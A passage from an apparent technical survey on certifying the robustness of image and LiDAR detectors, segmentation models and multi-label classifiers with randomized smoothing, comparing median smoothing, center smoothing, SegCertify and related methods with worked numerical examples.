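2. In the vertical direction, they compute the shortest possible overlap between the box and the target directly.
3. Seen from above, they draw one convex outline that contains the box at every allowed position and angle. The part of the box outside the target can't be larger than the part of the outline outside the target. Subtracting that area from the area of the box gives a lower bound on the shared area.
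4. For the union, they add the volume of the target to that of the largest allowed box, then subtract a lower bound on the intersection of the two, which they find in the same way.

This bound can be far below the lowest possible IoU. Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box is correct except for its angle, which may be off by up to 5 degrees either way. The lowest possible IoU is 0.90. The rectangle enclosing all the rotated boxes measures about 4.16 by 2.34 metres, so 1.74 square metres of it lie outside the target. The guaranteed intersection is then 6.26 of the target's 8 square metres and the union is at most 9.74, so the bound is only 0.64.

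Loose geometric bounds may explain part of the gap between the certificates and the attacks. Huang and colleagues used 62 simulated street scenes and counted how often the IoU stayed at or above 0.5. For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, they certified the smoothed version of CLOCs, a camera and LiDAR detector, in 53.2% of the scenes. A search over all angles in steps of 0.01 degrees found no failure in 98.4%. For FocalsConv, another camera and LiDAR detector, they certified none of the scenes for rotations of up to 10 degrees, although the search found no failure in any of them.

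The stated 95% confidence also needs correcting. The printed algorithm divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the 600 angle intervals, but each interval requires 14 bounds, two for each of the seven numbers. The union bound therefore supports only 30% confidence. Dividing by 14 as well would restore the 95% and widen the margins for sampling error by about a sixth.

Chiang and colleagues used randomized smoothing to compute worst-case IoUs for upright boxes in 2020, and center smoothing certified the Jaccard distance directly in 2021. *COMMIT* later gave as one reason for its new method that "randomized smoothing cannot provide worst-case certification for IoU", and Huang, Chu and colleagues kept this statement when they published the work at a conference in 2025. The statement was already out of date as a general claim, although the probability-shift bound does produce only probabilities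 and percentiles, so a certificate for IoU needs a further step. *COMMIT* adds a bound for rotated boxes in three dimensions, which it also obtains from randomized smoothing.

### Comparison with center smoothing

If the target is the smoothed model's own box on the clean image, median smoothing gives the same kind of guarantee as center smoothing: a limit on how far the output can move, with no need for ground truth. Recall the detector whose box is 100 pixels wide and shifts sideways under noise with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. With perfect knowledge of the noisy outputs, the two methods guarantee these IoUs:

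| Input radius | Median smoothing | Center smoothing, 2R | Center smoothing, 3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5σ | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.880 |
| ε = σ | 0.960 | 0.890 | 0.835 |
| ε = 2σ | 0.920 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| ε = 3σ | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.639 |

Median smoothing does better here because it has no constant factor. At ε = σ, each edge can move by 2 pixels, and the worst box has both edges 2 pixels inside the original. This detector never changes the width, so it cannot produce that box, and even this bound is slightly loose. Center smoothing accounts for the edges moving together but multiplies the radius of the ball by two or three.

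The difference grows when the bounds come from samples. At ε = 2σ, median smoothing with 2,000 noisy copies and the settings of Chiang and colleagues would guarantee an IoU of about 0.91. Center smoothing guaranteed only 0.61, using 10,000 copies for the certificate. Much of this gap comes from the statistics rather than the smoothing method, since the exact binomial calculation described for center smoothing would have raised its guarantee to about 0.72.

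Center smoothing can guarantee a higher IoU than median smoothing when errors in different edges rarely occur together. Suppose a detector returns the correct box, 100 by 100 pixels, on 60% of the noisy copies. On the other 40%, exactly one edge is 5 pixels too far in, and each edge is wrong on 10% of all copies. At ε = 1.5σ, the lower and upper percentiles are 6.7 and 93.3. Since 10% is more than 6.7%, the bounds for each edge include its faulty position. Median smoothing must allow for all four errors at once, which gives a box of 90 by 90 pixels with an IoU of 0.81. Every noisy box has an IoU of at least 0.95 with the correct one, so R is 0.05 and center smoothing guarantees an IoU of 0.90 with the exact center and 0.85 with the factor of three.

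If both methods return the same box and R is small, median smoothing can lose at most about 4R of overlap in this way, compared with 2R or 3R for center smoothing. In any box within Jaccard distance R of the returned box, each edge is displaced by at most about R times the returned box's width or height. The percentile bounds for each edge must lie within about the same distance, because the ball of such boxes contains enough of the noisy boxes to determine these bounds. Each of the four edges therefore reduces the overlap by at most about R. In the last example, median smoothing lost 0.19, which is 3.8R.

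Median smoothing is harder to apply to rotated boxes because it needs the geometric step in *COMMIT*. Center smoothing doesn't need this step, since the Jaccard distance is a metric for regions of any shape. Suppose noise only rotates the box of the earlier 4 by 2 metre vehicle, by a normally distributed angle with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. At ε = σ, the percentiles allow the median angle to move by 5 degrees, and *COMMIT*'s formula guarantees an IoU of 0.64. Center smoothing guarantees 0.74 with the factor of two and 0.61 with the factor of three. Computing the lowest IoU over the allowed angles exactly would give 0.90, so most of median smoothing's loss here comes from *COMMIT*'s overlap formula.

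Center smoothing also compares more favorably with separate coordinate bounds as the output gets larger. An outline with 20 points has 40 coordinates, and separate bounds would have to allow for every point being in its worst position at the same time. The factor in center smoothing stays at two or three however many numbers describe the region.

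## Certifying a detector that returns many boxes

The guarantees so far apply to a detector that returns one box. On a street scene, a detector may return twelve boxes for one noisy copy and eleven for the next, in a different order. Median smoothing takes the median of each edge over all copies, which requires matching boxes across copies. Chiang and colleagues handle this by rewriting every output as a list with a fixed number of slots. They then smooth the five numbers in each slot (four edges and a label) separately.

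### From boxes to slots

The program treats each noisy copy as follows:

1. A denoising network removes most of the Gaussian noise.
2. The detector runs as usual, including non-maximum suppression, and returns its boxes.
3. The program divides the boxes into bins. A bin holds the boxes that have the same label and whose centers lie in the same cell of a 3 × 3 grid laid over the image.
4. Within each bin, it sorts the boxes by the position of their centers, mainly from left to right.
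5. It fills the remaining slots of each bin with infinite values, so that every copy produces a list of the same length.

The program then takes the median and the outer percentiles of each number over all the copies. An infinite value means "no box" and sorts after every real coordinate. If fewer than half of the copies have a box in a slot, the slot's medians are infinite and the smoothed model returns no box there. All five numbers are infinite on the same copies, so the smoothed model never returns only some of a slot's numbers.

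With the bounds from the main experiment, a box is guaranteed to remain in a slot if at least 1,899 of the 2,000 copies put one there. If at least 102 do, the certificate can't rule out an attack that makes a box appear there.

### How one extra box spoils the list

Suppose a dog, a car and a person stand side by side, and the detector finds all three on every noisy copy. On 10% of the copies it also finds a bird at the far left. With sorting from left to right but no bins, the slots hold these boxes:

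| Slot | On 90% of copies | On 10% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | bird |
| 2 | car | dog |
| 3 | person | car |
| 4 | empty | person |

The medians are dog, car, person and nothing, which is correct. The bounds are useless, though, because 10% is more than the roughly 5% they leave out at each end. In slot 1 they stretch from the bird to the dog, so the worst-case IoU is 0 and the label is uncertain too. The next two slots fail in the same way. The certificate covers none of the three objects, even though the detector found each one every time.

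Binning the boxes by label fixes this. The bird gets its own bin, and each of the other three objects is first in its bin on every copy, so all three certificates hold. The bird's slot has an infinite median, so the smoothed model doesn't return a box for it, but the slot still counts as a box that an attack might produce.

Bins can't separate people in a crowd who stand in the same grid cell. A box whose center lies near a grid line may also switch cells from one noisy copy to the next. A missed box causes the same problem as an extra one, because every later box in the bin moves up a slot.

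Chiang and colleagues also tried sorting boxes by objectness score. This tends to put a low-scoring box last, where it doesn't change the positions of the others, but two confident boxes with similar scores can easily swap places.

### Certified precision, recall and average precision

Recall is the share of the real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its two label bounds agree and its worst-case IoU with the ground-truth box is above 0.5. They then define

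Certified recall = certifiably correct boxes / ground-truth objects

Certified precision = certifiably correct boxes / largest possible number of boxes

The denominator of the precision must allow for false boxes that an attacker adds. In the example, suppose the bird is a false detection. The smoothed model returns three correct boxes on the clean image, so its precision is 100%. An attack that makes the bird appear would lower the precision to 75%, so the bound holds under this attack only if its denominator is four.

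Chiang and colleagues write that they find the largest possible number of boxes by counting the "certifiably non-empty" slots. Taken literally, those are the slots that an attack can't empty, and counting them would give the smallest possible number. Their results suggest that the program correctly counted the slots that might contain a box. Dividing certified recall by certified precision gives the count per real object, and this count grows with the input radius.

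Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve traced by varying the objectness threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more boxes, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. Here each threshold also changes the contents of the slots and so creates a different smoothed model. Chiang and colleagues evaluated five thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8 and added up the area under the resulting step curve, so their certified AP summarizes five smoothed models.

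### Results on COCO

The main experiment used YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018, on 5,000 images from COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes with 80 object categories. The input radius was 0.36, with σ = 0.25. Chiang and colleagues did not retrain the detector on noisy images. Its AP was 48.66% before smoothing and at best 32.04% after, and the certified AP was 4.18%. Each cell below gives the AP on clean images, followed by the certified AP:

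| Bins | Sorted by score | Sorted by location | Sorted by location, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% | 5.85% / 0.14% |
| Label | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% | 8.58% / 0.32% |
| Location | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% | 8.03% / 0.32% |
| Both | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% | 9.49% / 0.44% |

The denoiser makes the largest difference, as expected for a detector trained without noise. Alignment also matters a great deal. When the boxes are sorted by location, adding bins raises the clean AP from 21.51% to 32.04% without changing the noise or the detector. Without bins, the median often mixes the edges of different objects.

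Lowering the threshold can reduce certified recall. With location sorting and no bins, certified recall falls from 6.80% at the highest threshold to 3.80% at the lowest, while with score sorting it rises from 6.00% to 7.03%. This fits the bird example, because low-scoring boxes enter a left-to-right list in the middle but a list sorted by score near the end.

These falls in certified recall also make some of the published figures slightly too low. Recomputing them from the paper's detailed results shows that Chiang and colleagues subtracted area wherever certified recall fell. A lower bound doesn't require this subtraction, because the smoothed model with the higher threshold still reaches the higher recall. Without it, the best certified AP is 4.21% instead of 4.18%, and the figure for location sorting without bins is 1.45% instead of 1.24%.

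A better base model did not give better certificates. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, scored 51.28% and 50.47% before smoothing, slightly above YOLOv3. After smoothing they scored 30.53% and 29.89%, with certified APs of 1.67% and 1.54%. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it.

They also varied the input radius, using the first 500 images and an objectness threshold of 0.8. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and the first row gives ordinary measurements without an attack.

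| ε | Certified precision | Certified recall | Possible boxes per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.30% | 16.07% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.13% | 13.46% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.39% | 10.79% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.86% | 9.10% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.82% | 6.78% | 43 |

Between the smallest and the largest radius, the number of certifiably correct boxes halves and the number of possible boxes doubles, so precision falls to a quarter of its starting value. With 2,000 copies, a slot counts as a possible box at ε = 0.10 only if the detector puts a box there in at least about 30% of them. At ε = 0.50, about 1% is enough, and many faint or mistaken detections appear that often.

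### A failed attack and four reviews

A certified AP of 4% is a lower bound, and the smoothed detector may do much better under real attacks. Chiang and colleagues tested this with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack that changes the pixels step by step to make a detector mislabel its candidate boxes. The attack lowered recall by only 1.1%, so they conclude that their bound is probably quite loose.

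One failed attack is poor evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. The worst-case recall lies between the certified recall and the recall under the strongest known attack. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the certified recall on all 5,000 images was 11.4% and the clean recall was 20.9%. If the attack result applies at this threshold, the worst-case recall could be anywhere from 11.4% to about 20%.

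This attack was also fairly weak. It took 20 steps and estimated each step's direction from five noisy copies of the image, while the smoothed model's output depends on 2,000. DAG was designed to change labels, not to find a faint extra box that would shift a whole bin. Chiang and colleagues report only its effect on recall, although the certificate is weaker for precision. It guarantees 30% precision, compared with 92% on clean images.

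A better reason to think the bound is loose is that it assumes every edge reaches its worst position and every possible box appears at the same time. There may be no single perturbation that causes all of this.

Chiang and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One of the paper's four reviewers thought the certified rates were too low for practical use, and Chiang and colleagues agree. Another objected that the first version used only the first 500 test images, which may not be a random sample, and that the differences between sorting methods were smaller than the sampling error. In the published figures, clean recall with the same threshold, bins and sorting is 16.07% on the first 500 images and 20.87% on all 5,000, which supports the concern about the sample.

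The reviewers also asked for AP, a second type of detector, a tailored attack and a discussion of speed. The final version includes all of these, though the attack is a general one adapted to smoothing, and the discussion of speed is mostly an admission that 2,000 runs per image take a lot of compute. It still gives no confidence intervals for gaps as small as the one between 3.97% and 4.18%.

The results depend heavily on the tricks used to get the method to work on object detection, although one reviewer complained that they make up much of the paper. Every row of the first table uses the same percentile lemma, but the certified AP ranges from 0.14% to 4.18%.

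### Smoothed detectors since 2020

The obvious improvement is a better denoiser. For classifiers, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced specially trained denoisers, including the kind that Chiang and colleagues used, with diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. Using ready-made diffusion models and classifiers, the method certified a larger share of images than any earlier defense for perturbations of up to 2 on ImageNet and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

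It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to detection. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion denoising on classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval, but not on detection. They measured accuracy with and without attacks but computed no certificates. Removing heavy noise lowered their smallest model's segmentation score from 79.3 to 61.3, and in one picture the denoiser erased a boat. In a smoothed detector, an erased object leaves an empty slot and shifts the later boxes in its bin.

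Light noise barely reduced the segmentation score, which was 79.0, but it gave little protection. The strongest of three attacks cut classification accuracy to 2.2%, even though it was not designed to account for the denoiser. Certification would involve the same tradeoff between performance and protection, because larger radii need more noise.

Chiang and colleagues suggested learning a better way to turn boxes into a list instead of using fixed bins, but no one appears to have published such a method with certified results. *COMMIT*, the later work on camera and LiDAR detectors, avoids the problem by certifying only one vehicle, the car directly ahead. Huang and colleagues call the extension to many objects straightforward, using the box alignment from 2020. The COCO results suggest it would be harder than that, because both clean and certified AP depend heavily on how the boxes are aligned.

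*ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies objects one at a time in images with many boxes, but it uses masks instead of noise and defends against patches that hide objects. It runs the detector on copies of the image with different parts covered. If one mask covers the whole patch, the attacker can't affect the detector's boxes on that copy. ObjectSeeker merges boxes from different copies by taking their union, so it doesn't need the boxes to be in a fixed order.

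The certificate guarantees that at least one output box covers more than a chosen share of the real object. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on IoU, because a box around the whole image would satisfy it. It also doesn't limit the number of false boxes.

Lébé and colleagues still described median smoothing as the smoothing method in their July 2026 survey of certified detection. No later smoothed detector seems to have reported a certified AP on COCO, so the 2020 figure of about 4% remains the one to beat. Detectors and denoisers have improved a great deal since then, so a new attempt could well do better.

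### A distance between lists of boxes

Center smoothing would make slots unnecessary, because it compares whole outputs, which can be lists of any length. The difficulty is finding a distance between lists that satisfies the triangle inequality, as Kumar and Goldstein's proof requires.

Measures based on an IoU threshold don't qualify. In the earlier example of three boxes 10 pixels wide, each shifted 2 pixels from the last, neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.67, and the first and third have an IoU of 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the second box matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other. If a match counts as distance 0 and a mismatch as distance 1, this violates the triangle inequality.

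Optimal sub-pattern assignment (OSPA) is a distance between sets of points that researchers also use for boxes. For a list X of m boxes and a list Y of n boxes, with n at least m and above zero, its simplest form with the Jaccard distance is

d(X, Y) = (smallest total Jaccard distance over all pairings + n − m) / n

Each box in X is matched to a different box in Y, and each unmatched box counts as 1, the same as a pair with no overlap. Two empty lists have distance 0. To include labels, we can set the distance between boxes with different labels to 1, which preserves the triangle inequality.

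Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues (2020), in *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?*, recommend distances of this kind because rankings based on an IoU threshold can change abruptly with the threshold. The last column below applies the formula above to their example of four hypothetical detectors and an image of five people.

| Detector | People found | IoU for each | OSPA distance to the truth |
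|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| D | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.5, A and B are equally good. C is the best of the four at a threshold just above 0.8, and D is the best just below 0.3. OSPA doesn't use a threshold, and it ranks A first. *JRDB* (2019), a benchmark for robots that move among people, reports OSPA alongside AP.

For lists of equal length, the triangle inequality follows from the one for single boxes. Combining the best pairing of X with a third list Z and the best pairing of Z with Y gives a pairing of X with Y. Its average distance is at most the sum of the other two averages, and the best pairing of X with Y has an average no larger than that. The proof is harder for lists of unequal length. *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* (2016) contains a proof for a related distance that uses a sum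 instead of an average.

A certified distance D would then limit the total damage to the list. Suppose the smoothed model returns ten boxes and D is 0.3. An attack could remove three boxes, lower the IoU of all ten to 0.7, or add four false boxes. At most five of the ten could fall below an IoU of 0.5, but you couldn't tell which ones from the certificate. Median smoothing, by contrast, gives a separate guarantee for each box.

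Which method guarantees more depends on how the noisy lists differ. Suppose the detector finds ten people in one grid cell on every noisy copy, and an eleventh at the left end on 10% of copies. Median smoothing certifies none of them at ε = 1.44σ, because every slot holds two different people across the copies. Center smoothing guarantees a D of 0.27, ignoring sampling error, because the OSPA distance between the two possible lists is 1/11 and the guarantee includes a factor of three.

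In another example, ten objects lie in ten different bins, and the detector misses each one independently on 5% of the copies. With perfect knowledge of the noisy outputs, median smoothing guarantees that all ten stay, since each is detected on 95% of the copies, more than the required 92.5%. But at least two objects are missing on 8.6% of the copies, so the ball for center smoothing must include lists with two missing boxes. That makes R = 0.2 and D = 0.6, which would allow an attack to remove six of the ten objects.

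The computation looks manageable. Calculating each distance requires finding the best pairing of two lists, and comparing all pairs among 5,000 noisy outputs would require about 12.5 million distances. Kumar and Goldstein's shortcut of trying only about 30 candidates for the center would reduce this to about 150,000. It is unclear whether anyone has tested center smoothing with OSPA, and the survey by Lébé and colleagues doesn't mention such a test.

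## Segmentation masks and label sets

A segmentation model assigns a label such as "car" or "road" to every pixel of an image. The pixels labeled "car" form a mask, and IoU measures how well the mask matches the true region, as it does for boxes. A multi-label classifier returns a set of labels for the whole image. Each pixel is either in the mask or not, and each label is either in the set or not. Majority voting, which fails for boxes, therefore works here if each pixel or label gets a separate vote.

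### One vote per pixel

A photograph in Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, has about 2.1 million pixels (1,024 × 2,048), so two noisy copies of it almost never produce the same mask, and a vote on whole masks would fail. SegCertify, the method introduced in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), holds a separate vote for each pixel. It abstains on unstable pixels and certifies the rest at a common radius. If it certified the whole image at the smallest radius of any pixel, one unstable pixel would spoil the result for all the others.

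1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies (10 in the image experiments) and note the most common label at each pixel.
2. Run it on n new copies and count how often each pixel gets that label again.
3. For each pixel, test whether the label's true probability exceeds a threshold τ of at least one half.
4. Return the label where the test succeeds, and abstain elsewhere.

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25.

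All pixels share the same noisy copies, so a larger image needs no extra copies, but it does need stricter tests. If each of 2.1 million tests had a 0.1% chance of error, an image could have about 2,100 false certificates. SegCertify keeps the chance of even one below 0.1%. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.1% by the number of tests. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, a single test would require 89 matching votes, and the correction raises this to 98. The Holm correction, which Fischer and colleagues prefer, starts with the pixels with the strongest evidence and relaxes the requirement as tests succeed. In this example, 97 votes are enough once about 77% of the pixels have at least 98. In the Cityscapes experiments, the Holm correction lowered the abstention rate by less than two percentage points.

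### Certified pixels can still become abstentions

Fischer and colleagues' theorem states that the smoothed model's output at a certified pixel stays the same everywhere within the radius, but the proof only rules out a change to another label. A label with probability above τ on the clean image keeps a probability above one half on the perturbed one, so an attack can't turn a certified "car" pixel into "road". But the attack may be able to push the label's probability below τ, in which case SegCertify abstains. To rule out abstention at the same radius with τ = 0.75, the label would need a probability of 91.1% on the clean image.

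### Results on Cityscapes

Fischer and colleagues tested HRNetV2, a segmentation network they trained on images with noise of σ = 0.25, on 100 Cityscapes images. They also ran the network on images scaled down to a half or a quarter of their width and height, then enlarged the masks. The accuracy below is the share of pixels with a correct, certified label, and mIoU is the IoU averaged over classes and images.

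| Scale | σ | Certified radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% |

The last row uses 500 copies and τ = 0.95, and the others use 100 copies and τ = 0.75. Shrinking the image removes part of the noise, which explains why the half-scale model still works at σ = 0.50. Without smoothing, the network reached 91% accuracy at full scale when trained with noise and 97% when trained without it. Smoothing raised the time per image from half a second to 93 seconds.

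The method also works on three-dimensional point clouds, where the task is to label the parts of an object. It abstained more often there, partly because moving a point can place it on a different part and change its correct label.

### An IoU bound from certified pixels

Fischer and colleagues compute their "certified" mIoU from the labels on the clean image and treat abstentions as belonging to no class. It doesn't bound the IoU under attack, because an attack could push an uncertain pixel beside a car over the threshold and add it to the mask.

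The pixel votes yield a valid bound. Let the smoothed mask contain every pixel that the base model labels "car" on more than half of the noisy copies, with no abstentions. This is median smoothing with a value of 0 or 1 at each pixel. A pixel is certified as "car" or "not car" if that label has probability above Φ(ε/σ), because the label then keeps its majority under every perturbation within the radius ε. Let G be the number of pixels in the true region, C the number of these pixels certified as "car", and U the number of pixels outside the true region that lack a "not car" certificate.

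Under any perturbation within the radius, the mask keeps the C certified pixels. Outside the true region, it can contain only the U pixels without a certificate. The intersection is therefore at least C and the union at most G + U, which gives

IoU ≥ C / (G + U)

U includes background pixels that the model confidently mistakes for a car. One mask can reach both limits by losing every uncertified pixel inside the region and gaining every uncertified pixel outside it. The pixel certificates alone therefore can't give a higher bound, although a real attack may not be able to change all these pixels at once.

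SegCertify mostly abstains where classes meet. Suppose the uncertified pixels form a band on both sides of a square object's outline:

| Object | Band on each side | C | G + U | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 pixels | 2 pixels | 9,216 | 10,816 | 0.85 |
| 100 × 100 pixels | 5 pixels | 8,100 | 12,100 | 0.67 |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 2 pixels | 256 | 576 | 0.44 |

In the last row, only 320 pixels (0.015% of a Cityscapes image) are uncertified, yet the guarantee falls below the usual threshold of 0.5. Fischer and colleagues' formula would give 256/400 = 0.64.

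Uncertain pixels far from the object can lower the bound even more. At full scale, SegCertify abstained on 11% of pixels, or about 230,000 per image. If all of them could become "car", the bound in the first row would fall from 0.85 to about 0.04. Most of them probably can't. A pixel that switches between "road" and "sidewalk" has no stable label, but it is reliably "not car", so the two-way vote certifies it as "not car".

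*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of fraction for an unsmoothed network with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. For the class "person" on Cityscapes, the guaranteed IoU fell from 47.4% without an attack to 31.8% at ε = 0.01 and 3.8% at ε = 0.1. The paper reports a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at ε = 0.1, but people cover few pixels, so overall accuracy can be high even when the guarantee for that class is weak.

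Small regions also degrade first as the noise increases. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports results on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of portraits with labeled facial features. With ordinary Gaussian noise, certified mIoU fell from 74.0% at σ = 0.02 to 5.4% at σ = 0.5, and the eyes, brows and lips disappeared before larger areas. At σ = 1.0 the abstention rate fell again while mIoU was close to zero, because the predictions had become stable but wrong. The paper's own method kept an mIoU of 57.4% at σ = 0.5, but it certifies robustness to semantic changes in the image, which is a different kind of guarantee.

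If the reference is the smoothed model's mask on the clean image, the guaranteed IoU is the number of pixels certified as "car" divided by the number of pixels that are either certified as "car" or uncertified.

### Pixel votes compared with center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein argue that uncertainty accumulates over the individual pixel certificates, which makes it difficult to give guarantees for large images and often leaves ambiguous pixels. Center smoothing avoids this problem by certifying the IoU between two whole masks.

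Uncertainty accumulates across tests, but taking more samples largely removes its effect. At τ = 0.75, increasing the number of tests from one to 2.1 million raises the required share of votes from 89% to 98% with 100 samples, but only from about 79% to 83% with 1,000. In tests by Massena and colleagues, SegCertify's certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 rose from 53.5% with 60 model runs to 83.1% with 80, because the extra runs allowed less noise.

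Tolerating a few false certificates also helps. Fischer and colleagues describe a correction that limits the chance of exceeding a chosen number of them. If we accept up to 100 in a Cityscapes image, a pixel needs only 96 votes out of 100 instead of 98. To keep the IoU bound valid, we subtract 100 from C, which lowers the bound from 0.85 to 0.84 for the larger object with the narrow band.

Drawing more samples won't remove abstentions on pixels whose labels are unstable under noise. Fischer and colleagues infer from the small effect of the Holm correction that most label probabilities are far from τ, so many of the remaining abstentions probably reflect real instability. In center smoothing, the same instability increases the radius R of the ball.

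The method with the stronger guarantee depends on how the noisy masks vary. If each of the 1,600 pixels in the band in the first row of the table above is in the mask on half of the noisy copies, independently of the others, pixel votes guarantee an IoU of 0.85. Any two noisy masks are then about 0.077 apart in Jaccard distance, so center smoothing, with its factor of three, guarantees an IoU of 0.77.

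The order can reverse when errors rarely occur together. The base model described earlier leaves out one of ten equal parts of the true region, chosen at random. Each pixel in the region is therefore in the mask on 90% of the copies, so pixel votes certify the complete region up to ε = 1.28σ and nothing beyond. Center smoothing guarantees an IoU of only 0.4, but that guarantee still holds at ε = 1.5σ.

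Kumar and Goldstein did not test center smoothing on masks. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* reports a test on 100 images from Pascal VOC, with the number of changed pixels as the distance. Pixel votes gave a better combination of mIoU and certified radius than center smoothing. The test didn't use IoU as the distance, so Kumar and Goldstein's proposal for masks remains largely untested.

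### Making the attacker share one budget

SegCertify treats each pixel separately, as if the attacker could use a different full-size perturbation against each one. In fact, the attacker has only one perturbation for all the pixels. Localized smoothing uses this constraint for models that label a pixel mainly from its surroundings.

The method divides the image into a grid of cells. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds little noise to that cell and more noise to distant ones. Let b_j be the sum of the squared changes that an attacker makes in cell j, and σ_j the noise level there. A label with probability p is safe as long as

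b₁/σ₁² + b₂/σ₂² + … < (Φ⁻¹(p))²

Changes in distant cells get less weight because the noise there is stronger. The attacker's total b₁ + b₂ + … can't exceed ε². A linear program then finds a lower bound on the number of pixels that keep their labels however the attacker divides this total.

For example, suppose a model labels each half of an image separately, with noise of 0.15 in the half being labeled and 1.0 in the other half, and every label has Φ⁻¹(p) = 2. Changing the labels in one half takes a perturbation of 0.30, while changing them in both halves takes 0.42. At ε = 0.35, no individual pixel's label is certified, but at least half of all pixels must keep their labels, although the certificate doesn't determine which half.

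If a clean mask has M pixels and a perturbation adds or removes at most K pixels in total, the IoU between the clean and perturbed masks is at least 1 − K/M. K should include only pixels that could belong to the object, because 1% of a Cityscapes image contains more pixels than most objects.

On Pascal VOC, with noise levels between 0.15 and 1.0, the linear program extended the largest certifiable radius from 0.45 to 1.15. With 10,240 noisy copies per output pixel, localized smoothing could raise mIoU by 6.1 percentage points over SegCertify's 46.3%, with a slightly larger average radius. However, each of the 15 grid cells needed its own copies, 153,600 in total. With the same total, SegCertify was better over most of the range. Massena and colleagues cite 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image for localized smoothing.

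### Coarser labels for unstable pixels

An unstable pixel often switches between related labels. If a pixel is labeled "car" on 50% of the noisy copies, "truck" on 45% and "road" on 5%, neither "car" nor "truck" can get a certificate. But the broader label "vehicle" has 95% of the votes and a radius of 1.64σ.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) chooses the level of detail separately for each pixel. It arranges the labels in a tree, in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". The program uses a first batch of noisy copies to measure the gap between the model's scores for the top two labels. The smaller the gap, the broader the label it then tries to certify on new copies.

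Anani and colleagues measure certified information gain, which gives less credit for broader labels, because plain certified accuracy would reward a model for labeling everything an obstacle. Their method abstained less often than SegCertify and scored higher on this measure on Cityscapes and three other datasets.

Broader labels improve an overlap guarantee only for the broader class. The pixel in the example counts toward a certified "vehicle" mask, but an attack could still remove it from the "car" mask.

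### Certified explanations

An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it influenced a classifier's prediction. Small changes to an image can greatly alter the map without changing the prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) turns the map into a mask by marking the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It then uses SegCertify's pixel votes to certify each pixel as important or unimportant, or to abstain.

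The IoU bound also applies here. If 30% of the pixels are certified as important, 40% are certified as unimportant and 30% are uncertain, the important region has an IoU of at least 30/(30 + 30) = 0.5 with the clean one. The share of certified pixels is higher, at 70%, because it also counts the pixels certified as unimportant.

Stability doesn't make an explanation correct. A method that always marked the middle of the image would get a certificate for every pixel. Anani and colleagues therefore add two other tests. One combines several images in a grid and measures whether the certified pixels fall on the right image. The other removes important pixels and measures how much the classifier's confidence drops. Among 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models, they found the best balance in layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, and RISE, which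 covers random parts of the image and records the effect.

### Certified overlap between label sets

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies an intersection size for label sets. Its base model returns a fixed number k′ of labels for each noisy copy of the input, and the smoothed model returns the k labels that appear most often. The certified intersection size e is a lower bound on the number of true labels among these k under any perturbation within the radius.

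If fewer than e of the k output labels are true, at least k − e + 1 are false. At least one of the e most probable true labels is then missing from the output, and each false label in the output must be at least as probable as the missing one. The output therefore contains at least e true labels whenever the e-th largest probability among true labels exceeds the (k − e + 1)-th largest among false labels. Jia and colleagues bound the true labels' probabilities from below and the false labels' from above, starting with the probability-shift bound for each label.

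Considering several labels together tightens these bounds. Suppose k′ = 1, k = 3 and ε = σ. The true labels "dog" and "person" receive 50% and 30% of the noisy copies, and four false labels receive 10%, 5%, 3% and 2%. If each label is bounded separately, "dog" could fall to 15.9% while the third false label rose to 18.9%, so e would be 0. But the two true labels together receive at least 43.7% of the copies, so one of them must receive at least 21.8%. This exceeds the third false label's limit of 18.9%, so e is at least 1.

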